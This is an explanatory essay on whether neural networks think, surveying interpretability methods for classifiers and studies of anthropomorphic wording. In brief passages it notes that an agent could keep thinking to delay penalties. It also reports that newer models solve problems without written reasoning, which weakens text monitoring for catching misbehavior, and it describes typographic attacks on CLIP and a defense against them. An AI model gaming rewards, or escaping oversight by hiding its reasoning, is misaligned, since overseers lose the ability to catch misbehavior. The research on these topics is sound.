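Hanna and Corrado's example is a corridor of ten squares with a goal at one end. The agent has two internal states. At first, it walks away from the goal in one and towards it in the other. Suppose it is in the first state, three steps from a reward of 1, and each step multiplies the reward's value by 0.9. Walking away earns nothing. Switching state and then walking to the goal takes four steps and is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, so the agent learns to switch. Walking straight to the goal without switching would be worth more, 0.9³ or about 0.73.

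In their calculation, after one round of improvement the agent switched state before walking, wherever it was. After four rounds it walked directly when near the goal, and after ten it had stopped switching. They prove that the best possible agent never takes a thought action in this setting, because an agent that thinks for a few steps before acting could take the same action at once and get the reward sooner.

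Thinking is therefore useful to an agent that can't yet choose the best action directly, but only if the agent already behaves better in some other internal state that thinking can trigger. The proof assumes that the environment doesn't change while the agent thinks and that no reward is negative. If there were penalties, an agent might keep thinking just to delay them.

An ordinary image classifier doesn't meet the definition because its only action is to return a label. It has no thought actions to learn, and training it by reward doesn't add any. This applies both to supervised classifiers and to the network that learned to sort brain scans by reward.

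A vision-language model does have thought actions. The words in its thinking section change the text it continues from, but only the answer counts towards accuracy. If the theory is right, reinforcement learning should preserve these words where they lead to better answers. Li and colleagues' results fit this loosely, since their larger model kept reasoning on mathematics and stopped on puzzles. The fit is only loose because the theory relies on a penalty for delay, which their rewards didn't include.

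To test whether language models meet the theory's condition, Hanna and Corrado had eleven of them add five four-digit numbers. Qwen2.5-7B was right 5% of the time when the prompt asked for the sum directly and 96% of the time when the prompt also contained the running totals. The other ten models improved too. But the researchers wrote the totals, which left the model with one addition instead of four. The test shows that good intermediate steps help, but it doesn't show that the models would have produced them.

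A second experiment comes closer to showing an agent that learns to think. Hanna and Corrado trained a network to move around a five-by-five grid. It could also output the symbols A and B, which had no effect on the grid. In its early training, A came before trips to the bottom right corner and B before trips to the top left. They then rewarded it for visiting both corners in that order. It learned to output A, go to the bottom right, output B and go to the top left. It learned much faster than a copy that couldn't output the symbols, while agents without the early training learned nothing.

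The symbols are intermediate steps that improve what the agent does, and nobody rewarded it for using them. But the researchers provided the symbols and the early training that gave them their effect, so this shows only that such learning is possible. The copy without symbols eventually learned a substitute. After moving down two or three times, it tended to continue to the bottom right corner, so its own moves could trigger the behaviour that A triggered in the other agent.

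### Planning in Sokoban

None of this requires an agent to consider possible futures. Search could instead happen inside the network between moves, without any visible thought action.

The game Sokoban is a good test of whether reinforcement learning makes a network think. The player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them, so a careless push into a corner can make a level impossible to finish. In 2019 Guez and colleagues used rewards to train a network on Sokoban, without giving it a planning procedure, and it behaved as if it planned. The network repeats its calculation several times before each move, and it could use those repetitions to work out which move to make.

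According to Hanna and Corrado, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) showed that a network of this kind had learned to propose and evaluate possible sequences of future actions. The methods included reading the network's internal activity and intervening on it. Dennett's intentional stance would require only successful prediction of the network's moves. This evidence goes further and supports saying that the network thinks in the sense of searching through possible futures.

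*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) gives a more mechanical description of how a Sokoban network plans. Some parts of the network represent the paths along which boxes will move, and the network extends these paths as it computes. On a very large 40-by-40-square level, the plan faded and couldn't grow beyond 10 to 15 squares, so the network failed. The paper also cites evidence that chess networks look a few moves ahead.

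The planning depends on the task as well as the reward. In Sokoban, an early push determines which later moves are possible, so a network that anticipates consequences earns more reward. When a classifier labels a photograph, the reward comes at once and the label has no effect on the next photograph, so the classifier gains nothing by learning to plan. Planning might help a model that chooses where to zoom before it answers, because each choice affects what it can see next.

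## What interpretability research recovers of the decision rule

Researchers found planning in the Sokoban network by reading and altering its internal activity. Interpretability researchers use similar methods on image classifiers, hoping to recover something readable even though the exact rule is far too long to read. Some methods are meant only to mark which parts of a picture affected the label, while others are meant to isolate the connections inside the network that produced it.

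### Heatmaps

A heatmap marks the parts of an image that, according to an explanation method, influenced the label. For the four-pixel classifier, you can make one by multiplying each pixel's value by its weight. The contributions to the "cat" score are 11.2, −115.5, 2.4 and 4.0, so the heatmap would mark the second pixel as strong evidence against "cat".

A ReLU network uses a different weighted sum for each activation pattern, so the simplest heatmap shows the weights that apply to a given picture. These weights are the gradient, the rate at which a label's score changes as each pixel changes. Another method, layer-wise relevance propagation, divides the label's score among the units that contributed to it, working back layer by layer until every pixel has a share.

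*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) used this method to compare two classifiers that were both good at labelling horses. The heatmaps for the first, a neural network, marked the horse and rider. The heatmaps for the second, an older kind of classifier called a Fisher vector model, marked the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a small tag naming the picture's source. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector model changed its label from "car" to "horse".

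The neural network also used a shortcut, which was the borders added to some pictures. It accepted only square pictures, so a program filled in the borders of the others, and for aeroplanes the filling was mostly plain blue. The researchers looked through heatmaps for all 20 categories without noticing the shortcut, and found it only after a program grouped similar heatmaps together. Changing how the borders were filled strongly affected the network's output.

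In both cases the heatmaps suggested a shortcut, and editing the pictures confirmed it. The edits matter because a heatmap can look convincing without depending on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back. If a heatmap of a bird looks the same afterwards, it can't show what the network learned about birds. They also compared heatmaps from normally trained networks with those from networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels.

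Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which uses the last convolutional layer to mark whole regions, passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it carries the gradient back through the network, produced nearly the same heatmaps when the weights were random. These heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without training. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one, gave a mixed result. The bird remained visible in its heatmaps after many layers had random weights, but the pixels counting for and against the label had changed, which someone judging by eye could easily have missed.

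*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results depend on the task. If a photograph contains only a bird, a heatmap might mark the bird whatever the network has learned. The paper therefore used pictures of two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test. The paper also notes that nobody knows what the correct heatmap for a real network looks like, so passing doesn't show that a method is right.

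A doctor might look at a heatmap to find out whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the score for a disease. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some of the most popular methods can't be relied on for questions like this. Their theorems cover methods that are complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Complete means that the pixels' attributions Φ add up to the difference between the network's output for the picture and its output for some baseline, such as a black picture:

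$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - f(\text{baseline})$$

Linear means that if the network simply adds up a separate function of each pixel, each pixel's attribution depends only on its own function.

A pixel's attribution may not show whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the score. Suppose a classifier takes a single pixel as input, and its score is 0 when the pixel is black and 0.5 when the pixel's value is 0.6. Completeness then requires an attribution of 0.5, however the score varies between those two values. If the score rises steadily, brightening the pixel further would raise it. If the score climbs to 0.8 when the pixel is at 0.4 and then falls to 0.5 at 0.6, brightening the pixel further would lower it.

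Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, relying only on such attributions can't guarantee better than random guessing about the effect of changing a feature. Attributions near zero don't show that a feature has no effect, but a study of clinical trials they mention took them to mean that certain entry requirements had no effect on patients' survival. The theorems concern the worst case, and the methods do work for a model that is a single weighted sum, but they also found failures in experiments on eight ordinary data sets, some of them images. They recommend changing the feature and running the model again, many times if necessary, much as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the tag.

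Even an accurate heatmap may leave out the criterion. The two-pixel network returns "edge" if the pixels differ by more than 0.5. For pixels of 0.9 and 0.2, the gradient is 1 for the first pixel and −1 for the second, and if the pixels swap values, the gradients swap too. Neither heatmap shows that the criterion is the difference between the pixels, because each gives only one number per pixel. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related result, that attributions to single features fail even for some very simple functions when features are correlated. It finds that attributions to groups can succeed.

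### Concepts extracted from a layer

Brown University's *New tool explains how AI 'sees' images* describes a picture of an astronaut that ResNet-50 labelled "shovel". An ordinary heatmap marked a shovel-shaped area in the middle of the picture, so a person could easily conclude that the network had found the outline of a shovel. Fel and colleagues designed CRAFT to show both where the network responds and what it responds to there.

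CRAFT collects pictures that the network labels "shovel", whether or not they contain one, and cuts random crops from them. It runs the crops through part of the network and records the activity of one layer. Then it looks for a small number of patterns that can be added together, in positive amounts, to approximate the activity for every crop. For example, if the layer has three units and the patterns are (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1), a crop that produces the activity (2, 3, 2) is represented as the sum of the two patterns.

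To rank the patterns, the program weakens them by random amounts and measures how much the label's score varies. Weakening a pattern that the network doesn't use for this label barely changes the score. This is better evidence than a heatmap that merely looks right, because it comes from changing the network's activity and observing the output.

People supply the names "dirt" and "ski pants" by looking at the crops in which each pattern is strongest; none of these steps produces them. Fel and colleagues hedge such names in another example, writing that the concepts behind "chain saw" "seem to be" the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. To check whether the groups of crops made sense to people, they showed volunteers five crops, one of which came from a different group. Machine-learning experts picked the odd one out 70% of the time and other people 61%, compared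 with 20% by chance.

People can usually see that the crops belong together, but they may pick the wrong name. The pattern they call "dirt" might respond to any rough brown surface, and the one they call "ski pants" to any thick, creased fabric. The ranking shows that the pattern affects the score, whatever the pattern is called. To test the name, one could run pictures of brown carpet through the network and see whether the "dirt" pattern appears.

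Some of the extracted patterns are shortcuts. Thomas Serre, one of the researchers, told Brown University that the patterns for "tench", a freshwater fish, include a white man's face, because many photographs of tench show anglers holding them. The fish's torso has much more weight, about 60% of the total.

### Units and features

Researchers can also study a network one unit at a time. In feature visualisation, a program starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase a chosen unit's output. Nguyen and colleagues made meaningless pictures with high scores in a similar way, but they targeted a label instead of a unit inside the network. If the picture fills with fur, the unit probably responds to fur. But the picture shows only what drives the unit to an extreme, and it may look unlike any photograph, so researchers often also look at the real photographs that activate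 the unit most strongly.

A single unit in a network often responds to photographs that have nothing in common. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes how one unit in CLIP may respond to mobile phones, rulers and other unrelated objects. One explanation is that a network stores many features as overlapping patterns across the same units, which is also the idea behind Gorton and Lewis's account of adversarial examples.

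A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate them. It is a small extra network that converts the activity of one layer into the activity of a usually much larger set of new units, then rebuilds the original activity from those units. In this study, only about 20 of the new units could be active for each picture. Training under this limit encourages each unit to represent a pattern that often recurs as a whole.

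Each unit's score reflects how similar the pictures that activated it were to one another, as measured by a different vision network. The best original units in CLIP scored 0.01. The best units in an autoencoder with as many units as the layer itself scored at least 0.57, and the best in one 64 times as wide scored 1.00. When 71 people were asked which of two sets of pictures was more focused on one thing, they chose the higher-scoring set 79% of the time, but only 56% of the time when the scores were within 0.1 of each other.

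These units are the best examples and aren't typical. A very wide autoencoder might also get a perfect score from a unit that responds only to a few nearly identical photographs, and such a unit would reveal little about how CLIP handles new images. An experiment with LLaVA, which uses CLIP to process pictures, is more persuasive. The researchers connected an autoencoder to LLaVA, and by raising or lowering the activation of one of the autoencoder's units, they could make LLaVA's text mention something that wasn't in the picture or leave out something that was.

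*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) improved the units for a small image network by making the autoencoder concentrate on features that already had a single meaning. After this change, the pictures that most activated each unit more often belonged to the same category. This measure favours units that match the categories people chose. A unit for grass would score badly even if it responded to nothing else, because grass appears in photographs of sheep, cows and footballs.

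A more serious difficulty is that the features depend on the autoencoder as well as on the classifier. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) found that repeating the autoencoder's training could produce quite different features. It proposed keeping each feature close to real examples of the network's activity, and reported that this made the features much more stable. One feature it found in the vision network DINOv2 responded to barbers but not to their customers.

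The stability may not have been real. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) reports that the runs agreed at the end because they had all started from the same features. When runs on a small language model had different starting points, the average distance between the features of two runs, on a scale where 0 means identical, ended at about 0.35 with the proposed method and 0.17 with an ordinary autoencoder. The paper also reports that the usual measure of agreement can exaggerate it, for both DINOv2 and the language model.

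If one autoencoder finds a "barber" feature and another doesn't, it is unclear whether the classifier uses such a feature. The feature may still be real, since there may be several good ways to divide up the same activity, just as a street address and map coordinates can describe the same location. But the disagreement makes it hard to treat a list of features as the list of terms in the network's rule.

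### A network trained by reward

Researchers have combined several of these methods to study a network trained with rewards to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and circular saws to reach a coin. The network outputs moves and an estimate of its chance of finishing the level. As with CRAFT, the researchers split one layer's activity into patterns, which they named after objects in the game. They then traced how each pattern raised or lowered the estimate.

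At one point, the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background appeared next to a wall and activated the pattern for coins. It is fair to say that the network mistook the shape for a coin, since the researchers could identify the pattern and its effect.

The researchers then changed the network's weights by hand to make it blind to particular objects. If they had named a pattern correctly, the edited network should run into that object more often and otherwise play as before. Each version played 10,000 levels:

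| Levels failed because of | Saws | Enemies moving left | Enemies moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Blinded to saws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

Enemies can turn round, which may explain the last figure. These results are good evidence that the names were right. But when the researchers made the saws invisible in the game itself, the original network failed 32% of levels because of them, compared with 12.76% for the edited network. The network must have had other ways of detecting saws that the researchers hadn't found. So a correctly named criterion can be only part of what the network uses.

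Reward alone didn't make the features readable. Two of the researchers judged 4% to 53% of the features interpretable in networks trained on only 100 levels, and 70% to 96% in networks trained on 100,000. The researchers suspect that varied training forces a network to learn features that generalise, which people find easier to recognise. The ratings were rough. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher called 53% of the features interpretable and the other 9%.

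### Circuits

A circuit is a small set of a network's connections that is enough to reproduce one of its behaviours. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) looks for circuits in vision transformers, which are image networks that use attention layers instead of convolution. Its method, Vi-CD, treats the network's components as points and the routes by which one component's output reaches another as connections.

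To find the circuit for "zebra", researchers start with photographs of zebras and use another program to make a copy of each with the zebra replaced by plausible scenery. They run both versions through the network. Then, one connection at a time, they replace the signal from the original photograph with the signal from the edited copy, a technique called activation patching. If the score for "zebra" hardly changes, the connection wasn't carrying anything important about the zebra, and they drop it. The remaining connections are the circuit.

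In a standard vision transformer, circuits with fewer than 10% of the connections kept nearly all the accuracy on pictures of their own category. The best competing method needed about ten times as many connections for similar accuracy. Circuits for similar categories overlapped more. The circuits for two breeds of corgi shared many connections, but few with the circuit for "revolver". The revolver circuit had more in common with the circuits for rifles.

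The researchers also used circuits to change what a network does. CLIP might label a photograph of a dog "espresso" if someone adds that word to the picture. The researchers found the circuits that carried the effect of the writing, calculated how their activity differed between pictures with and without it, and subtracted that difference. This reduced the success rate of attacks using large writing from 39.1% to 2.8%.

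The researchers chose the strength of the subtraction to cut the success rate by about 90%, so the size of that drop isn't informative in itself. It matters more that accuracy on ordinary pictures fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%, while accuracy on pictures with writing rose from 34.7% to 50.0%. Making the same change to an equal number of other connections did not work. The defence against writing around the border had a larger side effect, lowering accuracy on ordinary pictures from 57.1% to 49.9%.

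These experiments show that the circuits affect the labels, but the circuit found for a category depends partly on the photographs used to find it. When the researchers repeated the search with different photographs, the overlap between the circuits, measured as the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either circuit, was between 0.6 and 0.8. For example, two circuits of 100 connections that share 80 have 120 different connections between them, so their overlap is 80/120, or about 0.67. Żukowska and colleagues think the network contains several partly overlapping routes to the same label, in which case there may be no single circuit to find.

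The method also can't reveal shortcuts in the background. The edited copy keeps the original scenery, so connections that carry information about the scenery have nearly the same signal in both versions, and the method drops them. During testing, the dropped connections still carry the signal from the edited copy, including its background. If a network labels green hills "sheep", a circuit found this way could seem to respond only to the animal.

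A circuit is a list of connections that doesn't include what the signals on them mean. Suppose a bank's loan applications always pass through the same three offices. An investigator who identified the offices would know where to look and could stop the loans by closing one of them, but still wouldn't know the lending rule. For this reason, Żukowska and colleagues suggest combining circuits with studies of individual units.

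*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses the instability by running an existing method 1,000 times, each time leaving out about 60% of the example pictures at random. A component goes into the final circuit only if almost every run includes it. If the results for a component are mixed, the procedure abstains and leaves it out.

This comes with a mathematical guarantee, which holds with 99.9% confidence. If *p* is the chance of leaving out each picture and τ is the required level of agreement, the chosen components stay the same after any

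$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

additions, removals or swaps of pictures. With the researchers' usual settings for images, *p* = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the fraction is about 1.17, which rounds down to 1. The guarantee therefore covers a change to only one picture, although other settings allow more.

On ImageNet, these circuits labelled 95% of the pictures correctly with about a third of the network's components, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits with 70% of the components and 78% for the whole network. These circuits probably outscored the whole network because the researchers tested each circuit only on pictures of its own category. On such a test, a program that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100% on crocodiles. On a set of especially difficult photographs, the circuits scored 94% and the whole network 7%. This may be largely because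 the circuits had lost the components that support other labels.

The abstentions may also exclude units that the network relies on. In the circuit for "digital watch", the method kept units that responded to watch faces and left out many that responded to hands and wrists. Anani and colleagues regard those omitted units as spurious. But if the original network does use wrists to recognise watches, leaving them out makes the explanation more sensible but less faithful. The circuit may be a better watch detector, but someone trying to predict the original network's errors needs to know that it uses wrists.

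### Short rules that imitate a network

Approximate rule extraction is meant to produce a rule that people can apply. A program collects the network's labels for many pictures and simple descriptions of those pictures, then fits a small decision tree that predicts the labels from the descriptions. The tree doesn't have to follow the network's calculation, so it can be much shorter than a tree exactly equivalent to the network.

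Researchers usually check the tree by measuring how often it agrees with the network, but this can mislead. If a network labels one picture in a thousand "shovel", a rule that never predicts "shovel" can still agree with it 99.9% of the time. Agreement on ordinary photographs also doesn't show that the tree will match the network on unusual ones. The two can also give the same labels but different scores, as Kumar showed.

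People can also extract a rule themselves, with the help of an explanation. Fel and colleagues tested this by showing people pictures together with a classifier's labels, and in some groups heatmaps or CRAFT's concepts too. The participants then had to predict the classifier's labels for new pictures, without explanations. These are averages over three sessions:

| Task | No explanation | Grad-CAM heatmaps | CRAFT |
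|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves, with a biased classifier | 62% | 82% | 94% |
| Leaves that only experts can identify | 75% | 83% | 86% |
| Red foxes and kit foxes, with hard-to-explain errors | 60% | 54% | 52% |

In the first task, CRAFT helped people work out a short rule, in their own words, that nearly always predicted the label. This is close to what a readable criterion requires. But there were only two possible labels, and the classifier's bias was apparently easy to describe once someone had noticed it. With the foxes, none of the study's methods helped, and people who used CRAFT did worse than people who saw no explanations. This failure matters because unexpected errors are one of the main reasons for wanting an explanation.

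### Building a classifier to be readable

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that, for high-stakes decisions, people should stop explaining unreadable models and build readable ones instead. She reasoned that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong about it somewhere, since an explanation that was right everywhere could replace the model. She also argued that readable models are often just as accurate, particularly for data in tables. Readable models are harder to build for photographs, because a single pixel means nothing on its own. Rudin and her colleagues built image networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures, so a person can see which examples influenced the label.

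A concept bottleneck model first scores the picture for concepts that people have named in advance, such as "red belly" or "hooked beak". It then chooses the label using only these scores, often with a simple weighted sum. If the model labels a bird a hawk because of a high score for "hooked beak", a person can look at the beak, correct the score if it is wrong, and see whether the label changes.

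This makes the last step readable, but a neural network still computes "hooked beak" from the pixels. Suppose every bird with a red belly in the training photographs also has a crest. The model could learn to raise the "red belly" score when it detects a crest, and nobody would notice while testing it on similar photographs. The label would then be wrong, as "dirt" might be in CRAFT, except that here people choose the name before training rather than after.

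Bader and colleagues tested this in 2025 with a benchmark called SUB. They generated pictures of known bird species with one feature replaced, such as a different wing colour, and found that models often failed to detect the new feature. This suggests that the score for a named concept partly reflects which species the bird looks like, as well as the feature itself. The generated pictures may have made the task somewhat harder, but a model that had simply learned to detect wing colour should have done better.

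Rudin's argument therefore applies to only part of such a model. A concept bottleneck shows exactly how the concept scores lead to the label, but researchers still have to change pictures to test whether the scores mean what their names suggest, as with any other classifier.

### Moving away from complete explanation

Some researchers who once hoped to explain networks completely now have narrower aims. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and seven colleagues, December 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems in AI safety and measuring progress on them.

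Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had long aimed at "fully understanding the mechanisms" of neural networks by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. As of December 2026, it concentrates more on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include that the team increasingly needs to investigate why models have misbehaved, and that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, which makes reading their text a less reliable way to catch misbehavior.

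These reasons concern large language models. An image classifier that only returns labels is usually far smaller, and it produces no written reasoning to monitor and takes no actions to investigate. The change of priorities is therefore only weak evidence about whether researchers could fully explain a classifier like ResNet-50.

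## Whether mental words change what readers believe

Most people learn about classifiers from sentences like "the network was confused" rather than by examining their circuits. Critics say such sentences give readers false beliefs. Several research teams have tested whether wording has this effect, though mostly with descriptions of other kinds of AI.

### Two versions of the same articles

The most detailed test is *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took published articles about large language models or recommendation systems (programs that suggest films or products) and edited each into two versions, one describing the AI in human-like terms and the other in plainer terms. For example, new models in an OpenAI announcement "spend more time thinking" in the first version and "undergo a more in-depth computational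 process" in the second.

The edits changed grammar as well as verbs. For example, "AI is crafting content" would become "AI is being used to produce content". Freire and colleagues suspect that grammar matters too, because a verb like "says" can lead readers to treat its subject as a speaker with intentions.

The participants lived in the United States and had no training in computer science or AI. Each answered a survey before and after reading seven or eight pages. The researchers dropped anyone who got more than two of nine comprehension questions wrong, which left 815 people. Of these, 337 read about language models and 381 about recommendation systems, with roughly half of each group reading each version. The other 97 read articles warning of severe dangers from AI. This last group was a check on the method, because if even those articles changed nobody's mind, the test would be unlikely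 to detect an effect of wording.

People who read about language models became 0.13 points more positive about AI's impact on society, on a five-point scale, whether or not the text used human-like wording. People who read about recommendation systems became 0.10 points more positive with human-like wording and 0.05 points more positive without it. The effect of the wording was therefore zero for language models and 0.05 points for recommendation systems, an average of 0.025 points.

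A Bayes factor compares how probable the results are with and without an effect. A factor of 6 in favor of no effect means the results are six times as probable without an effect as with one.

Hou and colleagues treat factors below 3 as inconclusive and factors above 10 as strong evidence. The table's wording column combines both kinds of article.

| Outcome | Human-like or plainer wording | Warning articles |
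|---|---|---|
| User's responsibility for harm | 6.7 for no effect | 4.8 for no change |
| Developer's responsibility | 6.4 for no effect | 3.3 for no change |
| AI system's responsibility | 7.3 for no effect | Inconclusive |
| Humans losing control of AI | 7.1 for no effect | Inconclusive |
| Whether AI will match doctors | 4.9 for no effect | Inconclusive |
| Preferring AI to a doctor | 6.2 for no effect | Inconclusive |
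| Whether AI will match teachers | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Preferring AI to teachers | 5.9 for no effect | Inconclusive |
| AI replacing experts | 4.9 for no effect | Inconclusive |
| AI replacing human interaction | 3.8 for no effect | Inconclusive |
| Last six outcomes combined | 9.2 for no effect | 7.0 for no change |
| Whether safety testing works | 8.0 for no effect | 37 for a change |
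| AI's impact on society | 8.2 for no effect | About 147,000 for a change |

The warning articles lowered people's opinion of AI's impact on society by 0.40 points and their confidence in safety testing by 0.32. The second figure probably understates the drop, because the two surveys used different questions about testing and scores in the other four groups rose by 0.13 to 0.27.

### How small an effect the study could miss

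A Bayes factor depends on how large an effect the researchers expect if there is one. Hou and colleagues assumed a typical effect of about half a point on a five-point scale. That seems too large, because even the warning articles changed opinions of AI's impact on society by only 0.40 points, and different wording presumably matters less than a different message.

They also repeated the analysis with the assumed effect halved, treating language models and recommendation systems separately. This time 5 of the 26 comparisons favoured no effect, down from 17, and the other 21 were inconclusive. The study is therefore good evidence against a large immediate effect, but weak evidence against a small one.

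The two versions may also have differed less than the researchers intended. The plainer one still used "machine learning" and "reasoning". Everyone answered the same survey questions, some of which described a chatbot that "gives incorrect information" or AI systems that "act". The researchers counted phrases that present AI as acting independently as human-like.

A bigger limitation for the dispute about classifiers is that none of the questions were about what readers thought the system was doing. A reader could come to believe that a network hesitates over difficult pictures without changing their mind about whether AI will replace doctors.

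In a writing task, participants described a picture of a conversation between a person and a chatbot, and a language model counted the human-like phrases in their descriptions. Among people who had read about language models, a Bayes factor of 18 favored no difference between the two versions. These readers don't seem to have picked up the vocabulary, though what people write may not reflect what they believe.

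### Trust in products and cars

Two of the critics, Inie and Bender, had already tested whether human-like wording makes people trust a product more. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) invented eight pairs of similar products, such as two drones or two personal assistants, and wrote a human-like pitch and a plain one for each product. For each pair, participants saw one product, chosen at random, with its human-like pitch and the other with its plain one. The researchers then asked them which product they would trust more for themselves, which they thought would give its users better output, or both questions in turn.

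The 954 participants chose the product with the human-like pitch 51% of the time on each question, not significantly different from half. One exception was in the first of two studies, where the human-like pitches for recommendation systems and personal assistants used words that imply thinking, such as "know", "believe" or "decide". When asked which of these products they would trust for themselves, participants chose the one with the human-like pitch 56.5% of the time.

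To test whether the words or the products were responsible, the researchers used this kind of wording for tutoring and shopping apps in the second study, and the figure fell to 49.8%. They also presented the recommendation systems and assistants as independent agents, and people still chose the human-like version 55% of the time, compared with only 43% for drones in the first study. The effect therefore seems to depend more on the product than on words for thinking. Some of it may also be chance, since 5 of the 32 pairwise comparisons were statistically significant and luck alone would be expected to produce one or two.

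One product, DermAI Scan, resembled an image classifier. It offered online diagnoses, and at least one participant understood that it worked by comparing photographs. In the first study, 85 people chose it when the pitch was human-like and 87 when it was plain. But the two pitches differed in biological metaphors, a category that includes "neurons" and "synapses", and not in words like "thinks".

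Age was the only personal characteristic linked to a preference. People aged 61 to 65 strongly preferred the human-like pitches, while those aged 66 and over preferred the plain ones. These groups had only 26 and 37 members, and it is hard to see why a preference would reverse at 66, so the difference is probably noise.

The plain wording also misled some participants, who didn't recognise the technology under its new name. In one pitch, the researchers replaced "artificial intelligence" with "automatic pattern matching", and a participant who chose that product wrote that they would trust it with their data "more than any AI". In another, they replaced "neural networks" with "weighted networks", and a participant expected that product to be more accurate because they thought it didn't use neural networks.

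In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, Dorsch and Deroy (2025) gave 478 people a definition of either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI", followed by three stories in which AI helped a driver to plan, park or steer. The stories were identical apart from the label. The label made no significant difference to how much people blamed the AI (3.50 out of 5 for "trustworthy" and 3.52 for "reliable"), how accountable they held it (3.47 and 3.53), or how confident they would be driving with it (3.42 and 3.50).

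But people in the "trustworthy" group agreed more that such systems "care about our well-being", and slightly more that the technology would be easy to learn. The difference for ease of learning is weak evidence, because there were eight such questions and a difference that large would occur about 5% of the time even if the label had no effect. For well-being, the figure is about 0.3%.

This is the clearest sign in any of these studies that wording can lead people to credit a machine with a mental quality. However, the label may not have caused the effect. This group had read in the definition that trustworthy AI "should care about ethical norms", so some of them may have been repeating that.

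### Expecting a classifier to see as people do

Changing the wording might have little effect because people think of AI in human terms anyway. Mueller makes this argument about image classifiers and calls the tendency "cognitive anthropomorphism". People can often tell that a blurred shape is a person even if they can't make out the face, so they may expect a classifier to cope with blur too. But blur often makes classifiers much less accurate.

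Mueller also points out that the standard ImageNet list has more than 100 dog breeds but no label for "dog". A classifier limited to that list might label an unfamiliar dog "Chesapeake Bay retriever". A person would normally be that specific only if they were sure, so users may think the classifier is sure too.

Mueller's article is a commentary that draws on research into how people and machines classify things, and does not report an experiment on what users expect. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't You See My Neighbor?*, came closer to testing the idea. They asked 149 people to predict whether a classifier would label each of 60 pictures as related to baseball, and showed them the classifier's actual label after each prediction.

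The researchers chose the pictures so that the classifier was right on 14 in each block of 20. Anyone who always predicted the correct label would score 14. Someone who assumed the classifier would label each picture as they did would score about the same, because people labelled around 98% of the pictures correctly. People who saw only the pictures averaged 12.0, 13.4 and 12.8 in the three blocks. They expected the classifier to make mistakes, but often on pictures it labelled correctly.

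This could be because they expected the classifier to struggle with pictures that seemed unusual to them, as Mueller's argument suggests, but the scores alone can't show why they predicted an error. In an earlier experiment, members of the same team found that people tended to attribute aspects of their own visual processes to a classifier and did not get better at predicting its labels.

In the second and third blocks, another group also saw the four pictures most similar to each picture according to the classifier's features. Their average scores were 12.3, 13.9 and 14.3, so the extra information helped, though the final score was barely better than always predicting the correct label. But these participants' own accuracy at recognising baseball pictures fell from 98.9% to about 93%, as if they had begun to judge the pictures a little more like the classifier.

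Nobody varied the wording in this experiment. But if people expect human-like vision regardless of how a classifier is described, removing "confused" from the description won't correct that expectation, though telling them where the classifier fails might. Mueller recommends training users with examples of a system's failures as well as its successes.

### What critics and defenders can still argue

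Critics can reply that these experiments tested too brief an exposure. Hou and colleagues' participants read for one session, while the public has been reading for decades about machines that think. A shift too small to detect in a few hundred people could also matter if it affected millions.

The experiments may also have tested the wrong readers. Hou and colleagues' participants were all adults, and 87% had some or extensive experience with computers, so the results are weak evidence about children or people who are easily misled. The study also excluded anyone with a computer science degree, so it can't test McDermott's complaint that researchers mislead themselves, which Freire and colleagues think still happens.

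These objections are reasonable, but none is evidence that mental words do harm. Critics claimed that the words change what readers believe, but researchers who tested this, including two of the critics, found little support for it. Anyone who now says that mental words substantially change the public's general opinions of AI should provide evidence.

The results also weaken one version of the argument about responsibility, that human-like wording leads readers to blame the machine instead of its makers. If it did, the responsibility rankings should have differed between the two versions, and they didn't. Brookings' argument about laws is less affected, because a statute's wording can determine who is liable whatever the public believes. The experiments also don't show whether mental words are accurate.

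The burden of proof has shifted much less for image classifiers. The main worry about "confused" is that people will expect a classifier to hesitate, or to fail on the same pictures as they do. None of the three experiments on wording measured either expectation.

### A study of "thinking" and "confused"

None of these studies varied the words "thinking" and "confused" in a description of an image classifier. Hou and colleagues varied "thinking" in descriptions of language models, but they changed many other things at the same time, so their results don't show the effect of that word alone.

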